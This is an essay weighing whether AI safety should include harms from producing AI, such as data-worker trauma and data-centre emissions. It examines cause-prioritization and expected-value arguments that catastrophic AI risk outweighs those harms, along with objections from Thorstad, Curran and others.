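# Should AI safety leave out the harms of producing AI? The cause-prioritization arguments and the evidence

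## What production harms are and why some would leave them out of AI safety

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its work concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, and especially existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Building AI also harms people and places in more ordinary ways. Developers depend on data work, the human labor of labeling, rating, writing and filtering the material they train their systems on. Some data workers earn very little, and some are traumatized by what they have to read or watch. Data centers use electricity and water, and they pollute. Some people who worry about catastrophe think AI safety should leave these harms out.

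*Production harms* are harms that arise in making and running AI systems, whatever the systems then do. The main cases are harms to data workers and to the environment. *Behavior harms* come from what an AI system does, or from what people use it to do. Suppose a contractor spends months reading descriptions of violence so that a chatbot's filter can learn to recognize them, and begins to have nightmares. That is a production harm, and it would be one even if the chatbot never went on sale. If a bank's AI system turns someone down for a loan on incorrect or discriminatory grounds, an example adapted from CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*, the applicant suffers a behavior harm. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

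Environmental damage can be a production harm or a behavior harm. In *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) distinguish the impacts of producing, operating and disposing of AI systems from the impacts of applying them. For example, an oil company may use AI to cut the cost of extraction, and cheaper oil may then raise consumption. The extra emissions from that oil are a behavior harm, while the emissions from the AI system's electricity use are a production harm. A claim that AI does little damage to the environment may therefore be true of only one kind of harm.

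Published definitions differ on whether production harms count as AI harms, so neither side of the dispute can appeal to settled usage. CSET defines AI harm as harm "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system", which excludes production harms. The OECD's draft definition of an AI incident, as techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) describes it, covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of a system leads to injury, human rights violations or environmental damage, among other things. That wording could cover an injured data worker. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists environmental harm from developing and operating AI systems among its risks, with the energy use of data centers as an example.

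### AI ethics and AI safety

The dispute is part of an older one between two research communities. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes AI ethics as work on the problems of present-day systems, including bias, deepfakes, privacy and the carbon footprint of AI, and AI safety as work on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. In late 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started working on safety at OpenAI, said that the two communities "despise each other". Relations worsened in 2023, when two open letters drew wide attention to extreme risks. More than 100 AI professors signed the second, a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Volunteers who had collected signatures wrote in TIME that the most common complaint they heard was that the letter distracted from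 present-day harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways of handling the split: radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side; disengagement, in which they decline to discuss the differences; compartmentalized coexistence, in which they share venues but pursue separate agendas; and critical bridging, in which they state their disagreements openly and look for problems both communities can work on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor critical bridging. A safety researcher who leaves production harms to AI ethics has in effect chosen compartmentalized coexistence, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this division of labor leaves some issues neglected.

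### Cause prioritization and the three-factor formula

The case for leaving production harms out borrows much of its reasoning from cause prioritization, the practice of comparing problems to find where additional money or work would do the most good. The practice is central to effective altruism, a movement in which, as Häggström notes, many AI safety researchers have a background. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the standard method around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours adopted that form, which it explains in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It breaks the good that an extra dollar would do into three factors:

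- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability (or "solvability") = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying them gives

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"Percentage solved" and "percentage increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the quantity a donor wants to know.

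Suppose, as an invented example, that solving a problem completely would save a million years of healthy life, so each percent solved saves 10,000 years. Suppose also that the world spends $10 million on the problem, and that a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.1% of it. One more dollar increases spending by 0.00001%, so it saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 years, or one healthy year for every $100. If the world already spent $1 billion and the other two factors stayed the same, one healthy year would cost $10,000.

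Neglectedness has such a large effect because it is 100 divided by current spending. The formula includes it because people take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case each 1% increase in spending solves the same share of the problem at any level of spending, and doubling the total halves the value of an extra dollar. The formula fits badly where returns are constant or increasing. According to the EA Forum page, Will MacAskill and two co-authors have proposed a replacement for the neglectedness factor that also covers those cases. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight regardless. 80,000 Hours also says that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons.

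Two of the organization's other cautions apply to production harms. First, narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. "Production harms" is a broad category, so counseling for people who label violent material might score well on its own even if the whole category scored badly. Second, scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, because a mismatch distorts the result.

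Judgments of scale also depend on moral views. 80,000 Hours says it takes a longtermist perspective in practice, and that people with other values can substitute their own measure of scale. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key, or the key, moral concern of our time. Critics tend to describe it in stronger terms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) presents it as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that the probability of extinction counts for more than, say, building a hospital. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a 0.01% reduction in the risk of extinction scores the same as saving 10 million years of healthy life each year. The organization calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain, but at any rate close to these, a small reduction in existential risk will outweigh most other things a person could work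 on.

### The exclusion argument

Writers seldom set out the whole case against including production harms in one place. Put together from remarks by different people, it has five premises:

1. Production harms are bounded. There is a limit to how bad they can get.
2. Production harms are reversible.
3. Other people and movements already address them.
4. The stakes of an AI catastrophe dwarf them.
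5. Attention, money and skilled people are scarce, so whatever goes to production harms is lost to work on catastrophe.

This is a reconstruction. None of the people quoted below defends all five premises, and several of them would reject the conclusion.

Someone might draw two different conclusions. The *priority claim* is that additional resources should go to catastrophic risk before production harms. The *scope claim* is that production harms are outside the subject of AI safety.

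The premises fit the priority claim fairly well. If production harms are bounded and reversible and catastrophe is vastly worse, catastrophic risk has the greater scale. If others already work on production harms, catastrophic risk may also be more neglected. Scarcity explains why anyone has to choose. But none of the five premises concerns tractability, and without it we can't tell where extra money would do more good. Even if a catastrophe would be a million times worse than all production harms together, extra money would do more good for data workers if it did nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health and whose causes few institutes study. Yet many scientists think ageing is very hard to solve, which counts against working on it now. The priority claim therefore also depends on the premise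 that more work on catastrophic risk would reduce it by a worthwhile amount. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, is "hopeful" on this point.

The priority claim is also about where the next dollar or recruit should go, so it doesn't imply that production harms should get nothing. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group working together spread out over several problems, even though one person can focus on only one or two.

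The scope claim needs a different kind of support from the priority claim, because neither implies the other. A hospital can spend its next million on intensive care and still count dermatology as part of medicine. Similarly, someone could regard data workers' pay as a matter for labor law, outside AI safety, and still think that improving it is the best use of the next dollar.

People who restrict the scope of AI safety do so by either severity or cause. Some count only catastrophes, a habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) document and oppose in *What Is AI Safety?* This criterion excludes both a loan that a system wrongly refuses and the trauma of a data worker, but it would include a production harm that was large enough. Others count only harms from a system's behavior, which include the refused loan but not the data worker's trauma, however many data workers are affected. *AI Safety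 vs. AI Security* (2025) comes close to this causal criterion when it defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes. Low pay at a labeling contractor is hardly an outcome of the finished system, though emissions from running the system might be.

The five premises are all about how much harm there is and who is dealing with it, so at most they help to justify a boundary by severity. A boundary by cause has to rest on a view about what "safety" means, and intuitions about that are less clear than they may seem. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, uses the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety to illustrate how hard it is to fix the scope of safety for any system. Many people would probably say that it isn't, though they may still want the same government to regulate exhaust fumes and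 brakes.

### Who holds something like each premise

The idea that the harms are bounded appears most often in discussions of the environment. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, calls the footprint of chatbots a "non-issue" for people who care about the climate, but leaves aside AI's broader climate effects. AISafety.info's *What about the environmental impacts of AI?*, written by specialists and volunteers concerned with the effects of future AI, draws on his article. Kunkel and colleagues accept that a single prompt may have a nearly negligible impact but point out that the total energy use of data centers is growing fast. Both claims can be true, and a bounded harm can still be very large. People who worry about catastrophe also don't have to accept that the harms are bounded. PauseAI, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, counts environmental damage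 among those dangers in *Environmental impact of AI*.

Hardly anyone argues at length that production harms are reversible. The premise is mostly the other half of a contrast, because writers on catastrophic risk stress that the outcomes they fear are permanent. Qureshi describes existential risks as risks of extinction or of "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment", and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* refers to "irreversible, widespread harm". "Reversible", however, can mean at least three things:

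- *Repair*: someone can undo the damage itself. A river may recover once a data center stops drawing water from it.
- *Compensation*: the damage remains, but the victims can receive something that makes up for it, such as back pay or the cost of medical treatment.
- *Changing course*: society keeps the ability to stop causing the harm, for instance by passing a law or rewriting a contract.

Often only some of the three are possible. Therapy may never fully restore a traumatized data worker, though a court could award damages and the employer could change the job for the next person. If pollution from a power plant kills someone, nobody can repair the damage or compensate the person who died, but a regulator can shut the plant down.

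Extinction rules out all three. A permanent loss of control over the future rules out changing course, and production harms contrast most strongly with existential risk in this sense of "reversible". But in this sense the premise also shows the least about production harms in particular, because society can change course after almost any disaster it survives, including wars and famines. Readers who take "reversible" to mean that the damage will be repaired will think the premise shows much more than it does. The ability to change course also does little for the victims if nobody uses it. LSE's *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment?* holds that AI's harm to ecosystems will depend on policy choices, and reports that oversight is fragmented or inadequate in many places and that some companies have run energy infrastructure for data centers without environmental permits.

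One premise for leaving out production harms is that others already address them. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists the usual replies to critics, including that laws for current harms already exist, whereas few regulations deal with extinction. LSE finds, however, that AI regulation concentrates on ethics and privacy and neglects explicit environmental impacts. Qureshi writes that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than on climate change. Applied to production harms, this comparison would have to follow the rule about defining a problem consistently. If everyone who works on climate change counts as working on AI's emissions, then the scale of the problem has to be that of climate change as a whole.

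AI ethics research has also paid little attention to production harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, and one of them labeled each paper with up to three risks based on its title and abstract. Among the ethics risks, bias in automated decisions has a count of 843, compared with 16 for the abuse of crowdworkers and data workers, 14 for energy use and carbon footprint, 7 for unsustainable data center practices, and 2 for mining and electronic waste from hardware. Their list of 56 safety risks has no category for any of these production harms. The method misses papers that mention a subject only in passing, and a separate count of proposed remedies has 59 entries for labor and crowdwork conditions, so data work gets more attention than the figure of 16 suggests. Still, a claim that production harms are already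 being handled well would have to rest mainly on work outside AI research, such as that of unions, environmental groups and regulators.

The best-known statement of the premise about stakes comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Häggström quotes him as saying that the possibility of a smarter digital intelligence replacing humans is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Hinton was comparing catastrophe with behavior harms, so applying his comparison to production harms goes beyond what he said. In the same sentence he added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He was ranking the problems and didn't suggest that anyone drop the lesser one. Qureshi goes further, calling the challenges of advanced AI the most pressing problems facing humanity, but that is also a ranking.

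Both camps argue that attention is scarce, but AI ethicists do so more often. The same forum post gives people's limited attention for AI as a reason to think that talk of extinction takes time away from current harms. When Häggström looked for examples, he expected each side to accuse the other of taking its attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers rarely complained to him about the actual work that ethicists do. He says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, but the pattern would help explain why a fully developed argument for exclusion is so hard to find. Häggström also doubts that attention is scarce in the way the argument requires. If the total is fixed, AI ethics and AI safety can gain attention only at each other's expense, but if concern about one makes people care more about the consequences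 of AI in general, both may gain. He treats the question of which model is right as empirical and still open.

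## Expected-value arguments that catastrophic risk outweighs other harms

The premise about stakes could support the priority claim almost by itself, because a small chance of preventing a bad enough catastrophe might matter more than a production harm that is certain, neglected and partly permanent. People who argue this way usually rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as saving 10 people for certain. One version of the argument counts only people alive now, and the other also counts future generations, which makes the stakes vastly larger and the moral assumptions more controversial.

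### Counting only people now alive

In an invented example, $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, from 5% to 4.999%. With about 8 billion people alive, the money saves an expected 80,000 lives, at $12,500 each. If it cuts the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it saves an expected 800 lives, at $1.25 million each.

Whether these are good prices depends on what else the money could buy. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the cost of saving a life with anti-malarial bednets at around $4,000. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million when it assesses safety rules. A government could therefore justify the program at either price, but a donor trying to save lives as cheaply as possible would reject it at both. To match bednets, the $1 billion would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 32,000.

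Many production harms injure people without killing them, so comparing them with extinction requires a common unit. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) assumes that sudden extinction would cost each living person about 40 years of life on average. On that assumption, the $1 billion spent on AI safety buys a year of life for about $310 if it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, and for about $31,000 if it cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million. Suppose, again hypothetically, that counseling for data workers produces the equivalent of one healthy year for every $1,000. Counseling then does less good per dollar than AI safety in the first case and far more in the second. The ranking depends on the size of the risk reduction, which nobody has measured. We can observe only one world, and it either suffers the catastrophe or doesn't. The spending could even raise the risk, since work meant to make AI safer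 could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give a much more detailed argument from the interests of living people. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of one over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. They then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis:

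- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the cut lowers each American's chance of dying by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years brings the benefit down to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

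The benefit exceeds the cost if the package cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. To defend the 0.1-point figure, they imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no independent evidence for it. The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, so the result is little evidence of the value of AI safety work.

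A government that follows cost-benefit analysis funds every measure whose benefits exceed its costs. Showing that work on catastrophic risk passes this test therefore doesn't count against spending on production harms. If better conditions for data workers or tighter limits on a data center's generators also pass, the government should fund those too. Only a funder with a fixed budget has to pick the best option and drop the rest.

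Bostrom concludes that, on moral views that count only people who exist or will exist anyway, reducing existential risk is "very important but not completely dominating". About six billion people were alive when he wrote. Losing 40 years from each of their lives would be an enormous disaster, but he places it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Where a person should work would then depend on where they could contribute most, so an experienced labor lawyer might do more good for data workers than for AI safety. Bostrom adds that some people alive today might benefit from future technology that extends their lives enormously, and even a 1% chance of this could make the stakes astronomical again. That chance would also give them a reason to want the technology quickly, which can conflict with wanting it to be safe.

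### Adding future generations

The stakes become much larger if possible future people count. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still argues that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would forfeit all of those future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. By his calculation, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should "Minimize existential risk!"

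Greaves and MacAskill defend a broader thesis, strong longtermism, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future. An obvious objection is that nobody can do much about the far future, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions, but reply that the world can enter "persistent states", which tend to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival also tends to persist, though less securely, so changing the probability of extinction has effects that don't fade. Greaves and MacAskill think a permanent takeover by an AI system, or by a dictator who used one, could also be a persistent state, even if it didn't kill everyone.

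Irreversibility matters so much to longtermists because the loss from extinction, unlike the equally permanent death of one contractor, recurs in every generation that would have lived. Some harms from producing AI also last a long time. Carbon dioxide from a power plant can warm the climate for centuries, but later generations will still be able to change course. If only living people count, the permanence of extinction adds much less to the loss, which is mostly their own deaths.

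To apply the argument to AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, which is below the expert estimates they cite. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that risk by at least 1%. Together, these assumptions mean that the $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, the same as the more favorable figure in the invented example. They then multiply this by the number of future lives, which they put at 10^24 in their main estimate, 10^18 in their low estimate, and 10^14 in a "restricted" estimate that assumes no space settlement and no conscious digital minds. By this calculation, every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one, and 100 on the restricted one. The same $100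 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives.

Even if the risk reduction were a hundred times smaller, at 1 in 10 million, AI safety work would still save one life per $100 on the restricted estimate, 40 times as many as bednets. But Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of this work, and their own comparisons show how much their argument depends on the AI safety estimate. Detecting the remaining large asteroids, their best-understood example, saves only 0.00003 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, far fewer than bednets. Pandemic preparedness saves 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets. AI safety, the example with the weakest evidence, is the only one that saves more lives than bednets on all three estimates of the future.

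One reply Greaves and MacAskill give to doubts about influencing the far future is that society could fund research into which measures work, or save its money until good measures become available. Someone who thinks the far future is beyond our influence would have to be nearly certain that no useful measure exists and that nobody will ever find one. The reply is reasonable, but it supports research and saving at least as much as current AI safety projects. Greaves and MacAskill also say that neglectedness is crucial to their argument, and that they aren't sure it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the most valuable long-term measures.

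Shulman and Thornley, who sympathize with longtermists, object that the longtermist argument justifies too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. They could cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Voters would never accept this. The same argument would lower the priority of production harms along with almost every other ordinary concern, including most of what governments do. People who reject that result for medical care can't consistently use the argument to dismiss harms to data workers.

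### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, but disputes the numbers used in expected-value arguments about existential risk.

Thorstad starts by noting that humanity has to survive every century, not only this one. If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 1% per century, the chance is about 37% for 100 centuries and 0.004% for 1,000. In a later paper, Bostrom argued that if 10^16 lives are still to come, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this is true only if the cut applies to the total risk over the billion years in which those people would live. To have even that tiny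 chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to reduce the risk to roughly one in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. We may be able to influence the risk in our own century, but probably not the risk a million centuries from now.

Thorstad also objects that estimates of the value of reducing one risk often leave out all the others. People saved from an AI catastrophe may have descendants who die out in a pandemic or a war. With a constant total risk *r* per century, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries, which is 4 centuries at a risk of 20% and 99 at a risk of 1%. At 10 billion lives per century, the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives falls to 4 × 10^10 or about 10^12, respectively. Thorstad reworks a well-known estimate for biosecurity, in which $250 billion reduces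 the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of the estimate's models put the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. If the total risk is 20% per century and the reduction applies only to the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health programs.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that estimates of 10^14 lives or more assume humanity will stay near the number of people its territory could support. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. According to a projection he cites, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

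The table shows how much these corrections change the invented $1 billion program's cost per life. It uses Thorstad's model, in which a measure that cuts only this century's risk by an amount *c* adds 10 billion × *c* ÷ *r* lives in expectation. For comparison, bednets cost about $4,000 per life.

| Lives counted | Risk cut of 1 in 100,000 | Risk cut of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
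| 10^14 future people (restricted estimate) | $1 | $100 |
| Future people, at a risk of 1% per century | $100 | $10,000 |
| Future people, at a risk of 20% per century | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| 30 billion future people, if birth rates stay low | $3,300 | $330,000 |

In each of the last three rows, AI safety beats bednets if the program cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 and loses if it cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million. Counting future generations no longer decides the comparison, which again depends on the unmeasured size of the risk reduction.

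With these corrections, a higher risk in every century makes surviving this one less valuable, because the expected future is shorter. People who think catastrophe is likely therefore have a weaker argument from future generations, unless the danger is temporary. Thorstad uses the name "Time of Perils Hypothesis" for the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, and says people don't always appreciate how much depends on it. The version of the argument that counts only living people doesn't have this problem, since their lives are at stake whatever happens in later centuries.

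Defenders of longtermism can reply that nobody should be certain of Thorstad's models either. Advanced AI might help to control other dangers, or people might live around so many stars that no single disaster could kill them all. Someone who gives only a 1% probability to a long, safe future of 10^14 lives should still expect 10^12 lives, and the $1 billion program would again save lives for $100 or $10,000. Greaves and MacAskill note more generally that large scenarios dominate an average even when they are improbable. A 50% chance that the future holds nobody only halves the expected number of lives, while a 1% chance of a vastly larger future can multiply it by 100. Thorstad's models also treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they don't directly cover an AI system or dictator that takes permanent control of a large population.

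The reply has some force. It rescues the argument, however, by giving more of the weight to outcomes that are unlikely and very large.

### Tiny probabilities and vast values

Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^24. The gamble has an expected value of a trillion lives. A person who maximizes expected value should take it, even if the chance were 100 million times smaller. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to follow such reasoning wherever it leads. Fanaticism would let anyone override any ordinary duty by describing a large enough prize. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument doesn't need most of its simplifying assumptions, but may need the one about very small probabilities.

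Ignoring probabilities below some cutoff would avoid fanaticism, but any particular cutoff looks arbitrary. A cutoff can also make a worthwhile joint effort seem pointless. If a million donors each lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points. But with a cutoff of one in 100 million, each donor would treat their own contribution as worthless.

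A better reply for AI safety is to specify which probability is tiny. The chance of an AI catastrophe may not be tiny, since many experts put it at several percent. The chance that a given program prevents one is small, 1 in 100,000 in the invented example. The chance that humanity will fill the galaxy may be smaller still, and the worry about fanaticism is greatest there. People who use the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, or who count only people alive today, don't need to assume anything about settling the galaxy.

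Proponents of these arguments have to defend acting on a 1-in-100,000 chance. Governments do act on small changes in risk. Shulman and Thornley note that agencies often base the value of a life on what people would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by about 1 in 10,000. But a road safety rule that lowers that chance by 1 in 10,000 for each of 330 million Americans will almost certainly save about 33,000 lives, while an AI safety program that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 will most likely save no lives.

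### Adding up small chances across many people

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, builds an objection on this difference. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives and the operation saves about 10.

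Curran thinks many people should still tell Arthur to save the patients, because of doubts about *aggregation*, the practice of adding up benefits to different people. For example, a bystander might be able to stop a train before it kills a man on the track, but only by making the passengers slightly late. Most people think she should stop it however many passengers there are. If enough small delays could outweigh a death, she should let him die when there are enough passengers. People who reject this compare individuals' complaints with one another. Some allow adding up in limited cases, so that saving ten people from paralysis may come before saving one from death, but they hold that a much weaker complaint is irrelevant when it competes with a strong one.

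Curran uses a test based on sacrifice to decide which complaints are relevant. A complaint counts against a stronger one only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to sacrifice their own interest for the other person's. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing would expose him to a tiny risk of being hit by a car. He is morally required to cross, so a tiny risk of death doesn't count against a child's likely death. By the same reasoning, the complaints of Arthur's 100 million people don't count against those of the ten patients.

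Curran argues that Arthur can appeal to the people who will actually die, rather than to each person's small risk, only when the risks are independent. If each of the 100 million separately faced a one-in-a-million risk, about 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. But an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone or nobody. Arthur can't tell the patients that he is letting them die to save 50 others, because he is almost certain that the research will save no one. She adds that her objection applies even if the catastrophe is likely, because the complaints are weakened by how little an intervention changes the risk. She thinks such small changes are typical of attempts to influence the far future.

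Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, agrees that headaches can't outweigh a death but rejects Curran's treatment of risk. Given a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-ten-thousand risk that 8 million New Yorkers will die, he would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation. He thinks looking only at each person's risk has absurd results. Suppose a lottery will select 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers to die. Each has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being selected, so that approach implies letting all 800 die to save a single named Californian.

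That example doesn't refute Curran's whole position, since someone who considers the people who will actually die can count the 800. Francis argues that in the all-or-nothing case, this approach fails to respect the separateness of persons, the principle that leads many people to doubt aggregation. In his view, the size of a person's risk affects the strength of their claim, but a claim against death is relevant to other claims against death even if the risk is small.

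The dispute has different implications for different production harms. Curran's reasoning favors data workers who are sure to suffer serious harm over billions of people whose risk of death would fall by 1 in 100,000. But her main example compares deaths with deaths, so one would also have to decide whether severe trauma is serious enough to make so small a risk of death irrelevant. Her reasoning may give less support to people who live near a polluting power plant. Each of them may face only a slightly higher risk of disease, so their complaints are also weak if each person's risk is all that matters. Their complaints are stronger if one considers who will actually be harmed, because pollution that affects enough people will almost certainly make some of them ill.

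The size of the program also matters. One donor may change everyone's risk by a trivial amount, but Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is that their whole package would lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 360. It's much less obvious that a complaint based on a change of that size is irrelevant. Even if Curran is wrong about risk, expected value might not be the only thing that counts, since people may have special duties to those they personally harm.

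### Outweighed or undercut

The arguments so far are about whether catastrophic risk *outweighs* production harms. If it does, helping data workers is still just as valuable, but the same money would do more good elsewhere. Some people in effective altruism make a different claim, that advanced AI *undercuts* work on other problems by making that work itself less valuable. For example, malaria research would be less valuable if an AI system were about to find a cure anyway. People give three main reasons for expecting this, and none applies very well to production harms.

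One argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk is that well-behaved, highly capable AI will solve the other problems. It might design cleaner power sources, or make human labeling of violent material unnecessary. But counseling can help a contractor this year, regardless of what AI can do in five years. Many of the obstacles are also political. Employers don't need a scientific discovery to raise pay, and companies that profit from cheap labor can use AI to defend their interests too.

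The risk that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone removes only part of the value of other work, so it doesn't support the argument that nothing else will matter. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a better labor law still has a 90% chance of delivering its later benefits, and people will enjoy the earlier benefits in either case. The risk takes more value from an improvement that needs 50 years to help people than from one that helps them next month. Higher wages and shorter exposure to disturbing material help people quickly.

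The last reason is that AI will change the world so much that it's better to save resources and wait. Waiting may make sense for a project whose methods will soon be obsolete, but less so for a data center that a company is building now, because its site and power supply may determine much of its environmental impact for years. AI development also causes production harms, but not malaria, so there may be more of these harms to prevent if the industry grows quickly.

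Undercutting is a matter of degree, and cheap clean energy or automated labeling could eventually make some current projects much less useful. But in most cases, anyone who ranks production harms second has to show that catastrophic risk outweighs them, which requires the uncertain calculations above.

### Present harms as contributors to existential risk

All of these comparisons treat present harms and catastrophe as separate problems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that they may be connected. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens our ability to respond to one, even if it might not destroy humanity's prospects itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to use nuclear weapons or to develop worse ones.

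Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how existing AI, or AI that developers could build within a decade, might act as a risk factor. Many of the pathways they describe involve power. Competition between countries over AI could discourage cooperation, lead developers to neglect safety and raise the chance of armed conflict. Technology companies may also become hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Other pathways involve information security. Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of AI ethics and AI safety papers, distinguishes "accumulative" existential risk, which builds up through many smaller disruptions, from "decisive" risk, which comes from a single event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

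Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis, and they trace causal pathways without estimating how much each adds to the risk. Their examples are mostly behavior harms or effects of competition over AI, so extending the argument to production harms takes further steps. The most direct link is the climate, since data centers add to emissions and environmental damage is a recognized source of existential risk. A less direct link is the quality of data work. If exhausted or badly paid workers label dangerous material carelessly, the filters that developers train on those labels may be less reliable. A company powerful enough to ignore labor and environmental rules might also be able to ignore safety rules. Weak regulation would then be a common cause of both problems, so stronger regulators might make a catastrophe less likely, but counseling for data workers wouldn't.

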